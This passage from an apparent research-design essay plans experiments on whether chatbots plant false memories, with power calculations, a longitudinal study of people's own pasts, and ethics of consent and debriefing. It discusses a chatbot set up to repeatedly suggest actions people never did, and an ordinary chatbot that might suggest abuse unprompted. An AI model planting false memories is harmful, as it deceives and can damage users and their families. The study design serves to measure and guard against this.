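The new actions should resemble the old ones. In Zindulka and colleagues' final test, people wrongly claimed to have worked on 39% of new solutions to problems they had seen before, compared with 18% of solutions to unfamiliar problems. If the new actions all involved gardening, participants could reject them without remembering anything about the session.

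### Results that would support or refute the claim

The main measure is how often people say "I did it" about the six actions they didn't perform. The table shows what different results would mean.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| "I did it" becomes more common with one suggestion and more common still with four | Repeated conversations make people misattribute memories |
| "I did it" becomes more common with one suggestion, but four add nothing | A suggestion can cause the error, but repetition doesn't add to it |
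| Belief rises, but people choose "the partner said it" and not "I did it" | The partner persuades people without confusing them about the source |
| "I did it" is no more common after four suggestions than after none | The claim fails for simple actions |
| The person and the chatbot that plants suggestions have the same effect | The error isn't specific to AI |

The first result would be stronger if recollection rose along with it. A participant could also tick "I did it" because she trusts her partner, without remembering the action. A high belief rating with a low recollection rating would reveal this.

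The fourth result would refute the claim only if the estimate were precise. A small study could find no significant difference even if four suggestions doubled the error rate. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand what size of effect would matter, such as a rise of five percentage points, and then show that the data rule it out.

If four planted suggestions cause many errors, but people who talk to the ordinary chatbot make no more errors than people who have no conversations, the study would suggest that chatbots can cause misattributions when somebody sets them up to mislead, but would give no sign that ordinary ones do.

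### How many people it would take

Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference power, and researchers often aim for 80%. To compare two groups at the usual 5% significance level, they can estimate the number of people needed in each group with this formula:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the real error rates in the two groups. The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for a 5% significance level and 80% power.

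Suppose 10% of people who talk to the ordinary chatbot wrongly say "I did it" about a particular action, compared with 20% of people whose chatbot suggests it four times. The sum in the brackets is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the squared difference is 0.01, so the study needs 7.84 × 25 = 196 people per group. If both rates are halved, to 5% and 10%, it needs about 430 per group.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 36 people per group and Chan and colleagues had 50. With a single yes-or-no answer from each person, a study with groups of 36 would detect a difference between 10% and 20% only about 22% of the time, and one with groups of 50 about 29%. For 80% power, the higher rate would have to be about 37% with groups of 36 and 32% with groups of 50.

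Both experiments tested each person on five false details, which gave more information than a single answer would, but their power was still limited. In the robbery experiment, people accepted an average of 1.82 false details when the chatbot replied to their answers and 1.34 when it didn't. Even if the real difference is that large, a repeat with groups of 50 would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time, so a failed replication would be weak evidence that the chatbot's replies did no harm.

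Some researchers have recruited samples closer to the size this study needs. Zindulka and colleagues aimed for 200 people, but they chose that number to answer a different question, whether people's estimates of their own accuracy matched their real accuracy. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people in each of three groups, for at least 90% power to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

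People also drop out of long studies. If a fifth of them did, the researchers would have to recruit 245 people per group, or 735 in total, to end up with 196 per group. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour. At that rate, a one-hour first session, four conversations and a half-hour test would cost about $57 per person, or roughly $42,000 in total. The human partners would also have to spend about 330 hours typing. A large university or an AI company could manage this, which suggests that the study is feasible.

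It takes more people to show that a chatbot and a person have about the same effect. If both really mislead 20% of people, showing that their rates are within ten percentage points of each other takes about 275 people per group, and showing that they are within five takes about 1,100. Comparing actions the partner suggested four times with actions it never suggested takes fewer people, because every participant provides data on both.

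Researchers should also compare the groups as assigned, including everyone they can still test, even those who missed conversations. Otherwise, a partner could look more persuasive than it is because people who found it irritating had left.

### Following people's own memories

The laboratory study can't show whether people come to misremember their own lives. A second study could follow people who haven't yet discussed their past with a chatbot. At the start, each participant writes accounts of 20 events and notes what she can't remember. A relative who was there writes about the same events separately, and the researchers collect any diaries or letters from the time. The relatives should also write their accounts at the start, because hearing a participant's version later could change what they remember.

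The researchers then randomly choose ten of the events for her to discuss with an ordinary chatbot over six months. The other ten show how much her accounts change without such conversations. Another group writes about their chosen events in a private diary. If their accounts change as much as those of the chatbot users, the changes probably come from going back over the events and not from the chatbot.

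A year after the first accounts, participants describe all 20 events again. For each new detail, researchers ask them whether they remember it, heard it from a relative, got it from the chatbot or worked it out themselves. The researchers then search the saved conversations for the detail.

In her first account, Ruth would say that she didn't know where her father was. In the transcript, the chatbot would suggest that he had left, and a year later Ruth would say that she saw him leave. Those three records would be strong evidence of source misattribution even if nobody else had been at the lake. Her sister's account of the jetty would add evidence that the memory is also false.

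The evidence would still not be proof, because people can recover real memories when they keep thinking about an event. In the Irish version of the mall experiment, participants reported more of their true childhood events with each interview. Researchers could check whether new details contradict the relatives' accounts and the diaries more often for events that people discussed with the chatbot than for events they didn't. Relatives make mistakes too, but their mistakes should be equally common for both sets of events, because the researchers would assign events to the two sets at random.

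The first accounts could affect the result, because writing down an event might make the memory more durable or, according to a disputed theory, open it to change. To check for this, the researchers could rely only on the relative's account and the diaries for a few events, and compare how much those memories change with how much the others do.

Errors may be rare in ordinary use, so the study would need a lot of people. If 300 people finished it and nobody made a clear misattribution, that would be reassuring for most users, but the real rate could still be as high as about 1%.

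### Consent, debriefing and events that researchers shouldn't plant

Researchers can't explain the laboratory study fully at the start, because people who expect false suggestions may answer more cautiously, as they did in the robot study when the robot warned them often. Participants can instead consent to a study that withholds its exact purpose and may give them some wrong information, but the researchers have to tell them everything afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed all participants, including those who dropped out, and let them have their data permanently deleted.

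A debriefing should also correct the errors. Participants could watch the recording of their first session to see which actions they performed. Spearing and colleagues found that two safeguards, watching body camera footage and actively looking for errors, largely reduced the harm that a misleading AI-written police report did to memory and judgement. The researchers should still contact participants later, because a few people in the Irish study kept their false memory for days after learning the truth.

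A false memory of breaking a toothpick is unlikely to hurt anyone, but researchers shouldn't plant memories of abuse, violence or abandonment, however useful the results might be. That rules out the suggestion Ruth received, although the dream studies of the 1990s used similar suggestions. In the study of people's own pasts, researchers shouldn't plant anything.

However, the chatbot could make a harmful suggestion on its own. The researchers would have to read the conversations as they happened and decide in advance when to step in, for example if the chatbot suggested that a relative had abused the participant. They could also give the chatbot more cautious instructions, as Akbulut and colleagues did after their pilot study. Such changes protect participants but make the chatbot less like the ones people use at home. Excluding people with psychosis or a history of trauma also protects them,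 but it may leave out the people a chatbot affects most.

Relatives would also have to consent, and some people in the conversations, such as Ruth's father, might never be asked. The debriefing could also start a family argument. Researchers could show Ruth her first account and the transcript, and tell her about the jetty if her sister agreed. They shouldn't tell her that her father never left, because her sister could be wrong.
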